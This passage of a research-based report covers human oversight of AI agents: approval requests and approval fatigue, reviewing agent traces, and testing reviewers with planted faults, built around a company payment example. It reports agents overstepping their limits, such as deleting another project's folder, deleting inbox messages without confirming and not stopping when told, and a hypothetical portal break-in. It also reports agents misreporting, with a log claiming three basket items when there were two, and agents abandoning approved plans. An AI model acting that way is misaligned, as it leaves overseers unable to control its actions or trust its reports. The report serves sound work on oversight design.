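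Broad categories probably made firm rules harder to choose. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But for private information, "never" would have blocked only requests that overreached, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They were setting a general rule without knowing what the agent would later request.

Yan's measure needs some care, because someone who reads "buy a $25 lounge pass" and agrees has arguably authorised the purchase. Yan also asked participants beforehand what they would want the agent to do, and the outcomes matched those preferences about as well with rules as with automated review. The experiment shows that the rules rarely settled anything in advance, but it doesn't show that people got results they disliked. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so that feeling was a poor guide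 to how much overreach they had stopped.

The day was a simulation with no real money at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

### Narrower choices when a real request arrives

Many agents offer "Always allow" beside "Allow once". "Always allow" usually applies to a whole tool, so permission to search one project folder can later cover the user's entire home directory. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, software that offers narrower choices, such as one file, its folder or the folder above. The user then gets a new request only when a later call falls outside the chosen boundary. In Maria's case, the choice might be between "this supplier, up to £2,000" and "all approved suppliers, up to £5,000".

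Sixteen people tried ConLeash and a conventional interface, with three comparable tasks on each. They gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional interface. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the agent's calls without asking because an earlier choice covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

More lasting permissions are an improvement only if their boundaries are right. The comparison recorded what people chose and how they felt about it, but not whether their choices stopped more harmful actions. It suggests that people will commit to a rule when they can see an actual request and a narrow option. Yan's participants had to choose before seeing any requests, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the point. ConLeash can't express time limits such as "allow for today", so it couldn't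 record Maria's "until Friday".

A system might predict a person's answer instead of asking. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed 205 people about sharing personal data with agents and built a model that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for the model's most confident predictions. But even if a system correctly predicts that Maria's director would approve a payment, the director has not approved it. Past approvals may also be a misleading basis for prediction, since Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue rather than preference.

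### Approving a command without seeing its effect

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that the wording of requests is part of the problem. They analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without showing its effects. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files or undo the harm, the user could not.

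Failures of human review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. People seldom file a report when nothing goes wrong, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

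Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user can then judge the actual changes instead of guessing them from a command. But nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so the system can ask the user before an agent opens a private login key. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the system succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

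Maria's company can let the agents prepare a batch of payments for someone to approve at four o'clock, since it can't hold back a payment once the bank has sent it. The approver would also see the batch's total, which Maria's per-invoice limit doesn't cap.

### Fewer, fuller requests or frequent short ones

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent worked. They say this approach gives a strong security guarantee, because sensitive actions wait for consent. It also puts the heaviest burden on the user, since one coding task can produce dozens of requests.

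The guarantee holds only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Of the 16 people in the ConLeash study, three said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always allow" just to dismiss them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from the company's coding agent. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But when 1,053 paid testers were each shown a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a session, only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

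An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the outcome. Anthropic was also explaining why it was making the automated check the default. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

Automated checks can reduce the number of requests, but a check for dangerous commands doesn't test whether the user authorised an action. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions through an earlier version of Anthropic's check. The sessions contained 291 actions beyond what the user had authorised, and the check stopped six. ConLeash, which tracks the user's earlier choices, detected 278. In one session, the agent had permission to work on one project but deleted a folder belonging to another. Software that doesn't compare payments with Maria's grant could likewise treat a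 payment to the wrong supplier as harmless.

The case for frequent requests is that they catch mistakes early, before they can spoil later steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their errors. Participants finished 13.54% faster on average when they checked during the task instead of once at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment studied errors rather than authority, but an unauthorised step can also have consequences that are hard to undo.

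Each fuller request takes longer, but the total time need not rise if there are fewer of them. At the median times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 60 bare prompts would take about 16 minutes, as would 29 requests in the Consent Ledger. A company that replaced each pair of short requests with one full request would therefore spend about the same time and interrupt its staff half as often. None of these experiments varied both the number of requests and how much detail they gave, so the best balance is unknown.

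The evidence favours asking for approval less often, with more detail in each request, before steps that matter, and letting software handle the rest. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes one such system, which runs scientific computing tasks. By default, its agents can read files and edit those in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter their own permissions.

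Maria's company could follow a similar pattern. A rule would allow payments within her grant, but a payment above her limit or to a changed account number would trigger a full request. The payment system should refuse anything that nobody in the company may authorise, rather than ask someone to approve it.

An agent can also ask less often by having the user approve a plan. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may find a plan easier to judge because it describes the work as a whole, though many rejections could simply mean they wanted something different. Approving a plan can't replace approving each consequential step, because agents don't always follow their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average.

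### What a recorded click proves

A log entry that reads "approved by the director, 10:42" doesn't prove that the director, or anyone else, clicked the button if the agent can click it too. Biometric Update recommends that higher-risk approvals require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey, a sign-in credential stored on a device. That is better evidence of who approved the request, but it doesn't show that they understood it.

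An approval is useful evidence that an action was acceptable only if people approve acceptable requests much more often than unacceptable ones. The ratio between the two rates measures its strength:

strength of an approval = P(approve | harmless) ÷ P(approve | unsafe)

A ratio of 1 would make the click worthless as evidence. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the ratio was about 1.7 (91.7 ÷ 55.0) for the bare prompt and about 3.6 for the Consent Ledger. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so even if they had approved every harmless one, their ratio would have been only about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.864).

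The same click can therefore be fairly good evidence or almost none, depending on what the screen showed and how many requests came before it. Tsipursky recommends recording the agent, its delegated scope, the person who acted, the version of the transaction shown and the decision. For the £6,000 payment, the record should also include when the request appeared, whether the director opened the email behind the new account number, and how many other requests the director had answered that morning. An auditor could then tell an approval given after two minutes with the email open from one of forty given in three minutes.

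## Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards

Maria's director can still refuse the £6,000 payment because the money hasn't left the account, but by the time Maria looks at the £1,840 payment on Thursday, the money has gone. She can ask the bank to recall it, withdraw her grant or write a narrower one next week, but she can't change whether the payment was authorised on Wednesday.

When Maria reviews a payment, she can compare the agent's report with what happened, while the director can only judge a proposal. But nothing forces her to review it, whereas an approval request holds up the agent until someone answers. A review can also come too late. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

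People rely on reviewing an agent's actions afterwards because they delegate work so they can do something else. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people check an agent that operates a web browser. Participants in the first study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who, as well as reviewing the agent's actions afterwards, set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and watched it work.

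A review can easily cover too little. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects as well. Someone who reviewed only the requested project could have found nothing wrong.

### Four ways to check a finished task

A reviewer can read the result, sample the trace, open the evidence behind the result, or redo the task. Many people read only the result. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 regular users of AI agents review finished runs of tasks such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. In half the sessions, participants could also open a diagram of the agent's steps. Every run contained an error, so the right judgement was always that the task had gone wrong.

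| What participants did | Sessions with a correct judgement |
|---|---|
| No identifiable checking | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both, but didn't compare them | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources, such as the instructions and the output | 17 of 23 |

One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results sheet, and assumed the screening had worked. The participant compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry. Maria would be doing the same if she expected one payment, saw one payment and closed the page.

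Comparing sources probably helps, but participants chose their own methods, and those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with. Every run was faulty, so the study also can't show how often comparing sources makes people reject good work.

Sampling the trace works only if the sample includes the faulty step. If one of 59 actions is wrong and Maria opens six at random, she has about a 10% chance of finding it. People also don't sample at random. In the third Microsoft study, participants often checked the parts that were clearly right or wrong, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

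*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) recorded how 14 people checked a web agent's answers. With an ordinary display of the answer, source links and a step-by-step log, participants often switched between the answer and their own browser. Some followed the log and repeated the agent's searches and filters one by one. In about a quarter of the trials they got right, participants went straight to the browser and redid the task.

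Redoing a task is a strong check, but it takes the time that delegating was meant to save. It also works better for questions than for actions. Maria can look up the supplier on the approved list again, but she can't pay the invoice again to see whether the first payment was right.

### What people missed in a full trace

In the first Microsoft study, 12 employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a research system that shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a pizza to an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

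In runs that finished in time and without technical problems, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium passes in ten of twelve. The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

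According to the log of the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, although the basket contained two. A longer trace can't correct a false entry, so a display needs records that the agent didn't write.

Participants found the trace long, repetitive and hard to pick up again after a break. Some still noticed problems but accepted them. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another got only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

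### Flowchart, citations or a list of requirements

The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished run. Twelve people took part, eight of them from the first study. One design was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. Another, the citation design, was a short explanation with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For example, when the agent estimated the price of museum memberships, one assumption was that the user didn't want to bring guests.

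| Summary | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 s |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages. Participants used each design on a different set of three tasks, so the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to find. Participants also took longest with the list and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. The list may have helped partly because it led people to check the details.

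For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts into one interface. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged answers with this interface and with the ordinary trace. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two, and half the answers were wrong.

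| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when rightly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when rightly accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. If so, participants caught no more errors overall with the new interface, and the gain came from two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

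The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.41 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. This would make it much less useful for a company to ask reviewers to escalate anything they felt unsure about.

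The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence in wrongly accepted answers runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the difference between the two interfaces smaller than it would be in everyday use.

### Why a sensible process and a green tick can mislead

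Participants in the second Microsoft study who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because successful and failed runs can both have one. For example, "Find the official prices, then compare four visits with an annual pass" is a good plan whether or not the agent finds the youth price. A flowchart shows the plan clearly but can hide the step that went wrong.

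Supporting evidence can have the same effect. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display showed some support for every criterion they could think of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but hadn't opened all the screenshots.

Green ticks are a further problem because they look like the result of an independent check. In the third Microsoft study, the researchers set the ticks by hand according to the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In the terms of Maria's display, the tick meant "reported by the agent" but could easily be mistaken for "observed". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence, although the new interface differed from the old one in too many ways to be sure.

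A tick can mislead even when it is accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

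Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the longer time includes the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

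Participants readily noticed faulty code when the checks failed visibly. Seeing a failure seemed to affect their later work only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, an alert about one bad payment may make Maria check the next payment more carefully, but not the one after that.

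Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't reliably help reviewers judge its actions. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information. Showing them its reasoning raised their agreement with it from 77.3% to between 81.3% and 81.7%, whether the reasoning was brief or long. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning behind it was flawed.

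Reviewers may catch more mistakes if an explanation includes the case against an answer as well as the case for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people AI answers to difficult science and maths questions that they probably couldn't solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. Based on the reported scores, people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against. These differences are modest, and judging an exam answer is very different from reviewing a payment. Still, it seems unwise to show reviewers only the reasons why a payment was fine.

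### Opening the evidence itself

HANSEL is a tool meant to take people straight to the evidence for a web agent's answer. In the 96 runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, only about a quarter of the agent's steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were steps such as homepage loads, failed clicks and abandoned searches. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that mattered and opens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted in red.

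In one example, the user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in neighbouring Highland Park. A person using HANSEL can see the wrong location in the search box, correct it there and read the new result.

The 14 participants each completed eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with the ordinary display. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks, and participants had to submit the right one. On the tasks they got right, they took an average of 167.7 seconds with the ordinary display and 130.4 with HANSEL, and they reported less effort with HANSEL. Accuracy was 75.0% with the ordinary display and 82.1% with HANSEL, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, accuracy was 60.7% with the ordinary display and 67.9% with HANSEL.

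Confidence rose here too, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants used the evidence pages to start their own investigation. Others checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected and accepted the answer without asking whether those steps were right. In a separate test, HANSEL missed about 14% of the relevant pages, so a reader who treats its selection as complete will sometimes lack a page they need.

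The diagrams in the study by Wu and colleagues improved accuracy more. Participants judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions when they could open a diagram, compared with 7 of 23 when they couldn't. Differences between the displays may explain why the Microsoft flowchart did poorly. Wu and colleagues' diagrams showed where each step got its data and sent its results, and readers could open any step to see its inputs and outputs.

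How much the diagram helped also depended on the type of error. In one run, the agent should have written non-fiction books to a third sheet, and the diagram had no branch for it. All five people with the diagram judged that run correctly, compared with four of six without it. In another, the agent accepted a CV with a fictional address as coming from someone in Europe. The diagram looked normal, and only three of the six people who had it judged the run correctly. By analogy, a diagram might help Maria notice a missing grant but wouldn't help her notice a forged invoice.

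### Taking part while the agent works

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, instead of relying on better reviews afterwards. The paper's spreadsheet agent, PISTA, pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. It explains the step and shows the formula behind it. The user can then ask a question, correct that step alone, or try an alternative without losing the original.

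Sixteen people used PISTA for one financial task and an ordinary agent for another. The ordinary agent made all its changes at once and then summarised them. When participants explained afterwards what each agent had done, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points about PISTA, against 2.94 about the ordinary agent. With PISTA, they also wrote instructions less than half as long and felt more in control.

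Participants did only slightly better with PISTA, completing 53% of the subtasks compared with 50% with the ordinary agent. Sessions with PISTA uncovered an average of 2.12 problems, compared with 1.75 with the ordinary agent, but these totals include problems that the software pointed out. Participants also trusted PISTA more, and one said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues regard this trust as earned through checking, but since accuracy hardly changed, it could also be the same rise in confidence that the other studies found.

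The comparison doesn't settle whether taking part is better than reviewing, because the ordinary agent offered little to review. A fairer test would compare PISTA with something like HANSEL or a diagram of the finished work. Taking part suits a spreadsheet that someone will have to defend line by line. Maria delegated her payments so that she wouldn't have to follow each one, but she could take part at a few points, such as the first time the assistant brings in another agent.

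### From right answers to authorised actions

These experiments on reviewing asked whether an answer, a piece of code or a spreadsheet was right. They didn't ask whether the agent had been entitled to do what it did. The two questions are independent, as four possible payments by Maria's payment agent show:

| | Within its £2,000 limit | Above its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | It pays £1,840 that the company owes | It pays £2,300 that the company owes |
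| Forged invoice | It pays £1,840 to a fraudster | It pays £2,300 to a fraudster |

The experiments tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, but an authority display has to help Maria tell whether an action was authorised. If the agent in the Medicare case had broken into the portal and returned the correct spending figure, a test of this kind would have counted its answer as right.

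Yan's experiment is an exception because it examined actions outside the assigned task. But it measured what people allowed before the agent acted, so it can't show whether they would have noticed the same overreach in a finished record.

Some findings probably apply here too because they concern how people read. A tidy sequence of grants could reassure Maria just as a tidy sequence of web searches could, even if one grant had expired. Links from each claim to its evidence should help her review faster, but not necessarily more accurately. Her confidence will be a poor measure of whether the display works.

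Other findings are less useful for checking authorisation. Redoing a task is a good way to test an answer, but Maria's willingness to pay the invoice herself doesn't show that the payment agent was allowed to pay it. She also can't apply the standard of the participant who was happy with five recipes out of six, because a payment £50 over the limit still breaks the limit, although she may decide that it doesn't matter.

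Authority is also easier for software to check in some respects. A simple program can always correctly detect that £2,300 exceeds a £2,000 limit, though it can't confirm that an agent found the best apartment. Maria shouldn't have to search a trace for violations of exact limits. Her time is better spent on vague grants, such as deciding whether "pay our approved suppliers" allowed the assistant to involve another agent.

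### Assumptions, empty searches and unused options in Maria's record

Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to know what the agent hadn't done as well as what it had. They valued the list of assumptions because it showed other paths the agent could have taken. They also wanted to know when the agent had looked for something and not found it. One participant ranked the requirements list first for this reason and complained that the flowchart and citations conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

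Missing evidence can be informative in HANSEL too. In one run, an agent used its general knowledge rather than a web page to name the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for such an answer, and the empty space would alert the reader.

Suppose that Maria's assistant looked for a purchase order for invoice 2207 at 11:13 on Wednesday and found none. The second layer of her display could include:

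```
Invoice 2207: £1,840 paid on Wed 2 Dec

The agents assumed that your permission allowed the assistant to use a payment agent, but your instruction on Monday didn't mention other agents. They also assumed that the goods on the invoice had arrived, but neither agent opened a delivery record.

Searches that found nothing
    Purchase order for invoice 2207
        Searched: this year's orders folder, Wed 11:13
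        Not searched: email, last year's orders

Options not used
    Ask you about the missing purchase order
    Wait until Friday, the last day you allowed
    Pay the invoice without a payment agent
```

The first assumption is about authority, and the second is about whether the company owed the money. Maria might accept one and not the other, so the display shouldn't merge them into a "2 assumptions" badge. Neither has a tick beside it, because nobody has checked them.

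The search entry includes where the assistant looked because readers can easily mistake "no purchase order found" for "no purchase order exists". If the assistant had instead found an order for £1,480, that would be a contradiction, and the display should show both amounts because someone may have swapped two digits. If company policy allows payment only against a purchase order, the default view should include the failed search, because the payment may have broken a condition of the grant.

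Producing the list of assumptions is the harder problem. The Microsoft researchers wrote theirs by hand. An agent could list its own, but it may leave out the implicit ones. Two participants worried that a short or empty list meant something was missing.

The company could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which questions to ask about every payment. Ordinary software would search the logs for a purchase order, a delivery record, an earlier payment of the same invoice, a recent change of account number and permission to use another agent. It would mark each as found, not found, contradicted or not checked. The agent could add further assumptions, labelled as self-reported. A fixed list will still miss problems that nobody foresaw, but reviewers could see which questions were unanswered.

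An agent could always have done countless other things, so it makes sense to show only the unused options that would have brought in a person, used less authority or kept the money in the account for longer. Even these can lead a reviewer to judge the agent unfairly in hindsight. If the invoice turns out to be forged, "ask you about the missing purchase order" will look like the obvious choice, although the assistant may have paid hundreds of genuine invoices that had no purchase order.

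Someone using HANSEL can correct a mistaken search on the page where it happened, but Maria can't do that with a completed payment, so she makes the lasting correction in her next grant. On Monday she might write: "Pay our approved suppliers, up to £5,000 an invoice, until Friday. Ask me first if there is no purchase order, and don't pass payments to another agent."

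## Testing whether people read the display correctly

Nobody has tested the displays of Maria's payment described so far, and even a sensible design can mislead people. Before relying on one, a company can show people a mix of records it knows to be sound or faulty and note what they decide about each.

### Questions and planted faults

The test team starts with the complete records and writes the questions before anyone sees the display. For the £1,840 payment, the questions and answers might be:

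- Who gave the payment agent its authority? (The assistant, out of the authority Maria had given it.)
- What was the most it could pay for one invoice? (£2,000. Anyone who answers £5,000 has read the wrong grant.)
- Did a person approve this particular payment? (No, a rule allowed it.)
- Has the supplier received the money? (The record doesn't show this.)
- If Maria cancels her permission now, does the money come back? (No.)

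Two people should work out the answers independently. If they disagree, the record is ambiguous and the team should repair or drop the case. Every question needs the option "can't tell from this record", because sometimes that is the right answer.

The team then adds faults to the chain. Each faulty case needs a fault-free version that is otherwise as similar as possible, so that people can't guess which case is faulty from an unfamiliar supplier or a large amount.

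| Fault | Faulty case | Sound twin |
|---|---|---|
| Expired grant | The agent pays on Saturday, after Maria's permission ended | It pays on Friday afternoon |
| Widened scope | Maria allows £5,000, the assistant passes on £8,000, and the agent pays £7,000 | Maria allows £8,000, and the rest is the same |
| Missing handover | The record has no grant from the assistant to the payment agent | The record includes the grant |
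| Wrong principal | The chain starts with Tom, who may only confirm deliveries | It starts with Maria |
| Permitted action that the user had ruled out | Maria wrote "don't pass payments to another agent", but the coded grant left this out, so the software allowed the handover | Maria's instruction didn't mention other agents, and the coded grant allows handovers |

The case with the missing handover should be scored separately. If the payment is finished, "authorised" and "not authorised" are both wrong answers, because the payment may or may not be valid. If it is still waiting for approval, the right response is to refuse it or ask for the missing grant.

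Software should detect an expired grant or a widened scope without human help, but it can fail, and people still have to understand its warnings. The team can therefore test each case twice, once with a correct warning and once with the default view wrongly showing the payment as within Maria's limits. Hossain and colleagues call for a similar study of whether reviewers notice a wrong or incomplete summary.

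The team randomly assigns people to displays and uses the same mix of cases for each display, because some faults are much harder to find than others. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% in another. At least two of the displays should differ only in how they arrange the facts, as the log and the Consent Ledger do. Each request should also use neutral wording. Yan, for example, described each action without recommending approval.

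### What to measure

The two most important measures are the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of faulty requests that people approve, and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of sound requests that they approve. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that appropriate reliance means accepting good output as well as rejecting bad output, so a test needs both rates. If a test measured only the unsafe approval rate, someone who refused every request would get a perfect score despite approving none of the sound ones.

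*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between how often people follow a recommendation and how well they tell good cases from bad.

The team should also record comprehension (the share of questions answered correctly), time taken and workload. Hossain and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a six-item questionnaire. The average score was 27.3 for the bare prompt, 44.3 for the chronological log and 43.0 for the Consent Ledger. The two fuller displays were considerably more demanding, which could matter to people who handle dozens of requests a day.

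Software can log which lower layers people open before they decide. This is useful mainly when the deciding fact is in a lower layer, because the team can then compare the decisions of people who opened that layer with those of people who didn't. Activity alone is a poor sign of how carefully someone is checking. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of their time not typing in the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, and 43% in the others. They may have been reading or thinking during that time.

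Participants also need to give a short reason for each decision. A person who refuses the Saturday payment because "the amount looks high" has made the right decision but hasn't read the display correctly.

### Scoring confidence

After each decision, the team asks how likely it is, from 50% to 100%, that the decision was right. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between that confidence and the outcome:

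Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of decisions, pᵢ is the stated confidence as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone makes four decisions:

| Case | Confidence | Decision | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired grant | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| Sound payment | 0.8 | Right | 0.04 |
| Widened scope | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.81 |
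| Wrong principal | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.22, so the score is 0.305. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Most of the error comes from the confident wrong answer about the widened scope.

A low score doesn't prove that people know when to doubt themselves, as Hoessly (2025) warns in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Part of the score depends simply on how often they are right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the parts by grouping answers by stated confidence. If people who state confidence p are right with frequency q, their expected squared gap is

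q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Averaging over all the groups and rearranging gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², so it is zero when stated confidence matches the success rate. Resolution measures how much the success rate varies between confidence levels. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall share of right decisions.

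This changes how the approval experiment looks. Hossain and colleagues describe confidence as better calibrated with the Ledger than with the log. If their scores refer to people's confidence in their own decisions, the parts can be compared:

| Display | Right decisions | Brier score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 68.3% | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Exact arguments | 73.3% | 0.187 | 0.196 |
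| Chronological log | 77.5% | 0.164 | 0.174 |
| Consent Ledger | 80.8% | 0.143 | 0.155 |

From the bare prompt to the Ledger, the Brier score fell by 0.067, and its uncertainty component fell by about 0.061. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from people being right more often, with little sign that they became better at knowing when they were wrong. A test report should give the score's three components separately, or at least the average confidence for right decisions and for wrong ones.

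### Why trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes

People's answers about whether they trust or like the display may not show whether they read it correctly, though they would be easier to collect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that such impressions don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person can trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. Provenance labels on news images raised trust even when some of the details were placeholders.

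Trust ratings don't reliably show how much control people would give up, either. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, participants rated their trust in an AI system and then chose how they would use it for a similar task. In 79.3% of high-trust trials, they chose to check the AI's output or reject its help rather than delegate fully.

People also don't always prefer the display that is most useful. In the second Microsoft study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants on average ranked the full trace last of four displays for overall preference but first for checking an answer. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people may avoid a display they hate, but it can't show that they read the display correctly.

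### From a balanced experiment to 1,000 requests

Half the requests in the approval experiment were unsafe, far more than most companies would see. Suppose instead that 10 in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment.

With the bare prompt, people approve about 5.5 of the 10 unsafe requests (55.0%) and refuse about 82 of the 990 sound ones (8.3%). With the Consent Ledger, they approve about 2.4 of the unsafe requests (24.2%) and refuse about 140 of the sound ones (14.2%).

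The Ledger thus blocks about three extra unsafe requests and about 58 extra sound ones, or roughly 19 sound requests for each unsafe one. That is worthwhile if an unsafe request could send £50,000 to a fraudster, but probably not if it could only misfile a memo. With either display, only about one in 20 refused requests is unsafe, so staff may come to see refusals as a nuisance.

Overall accuracy would be misleading here. It was higher with the Ledger in the experiment, but among these 1,000 requests it would be about 91% with the bare prompt and 86% with the Ledger. Someone who approved every request without reading it would score 99%.

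### When faults are rare

People would probably behave differently when what they are looking for is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons or tumours. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was there (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

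*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

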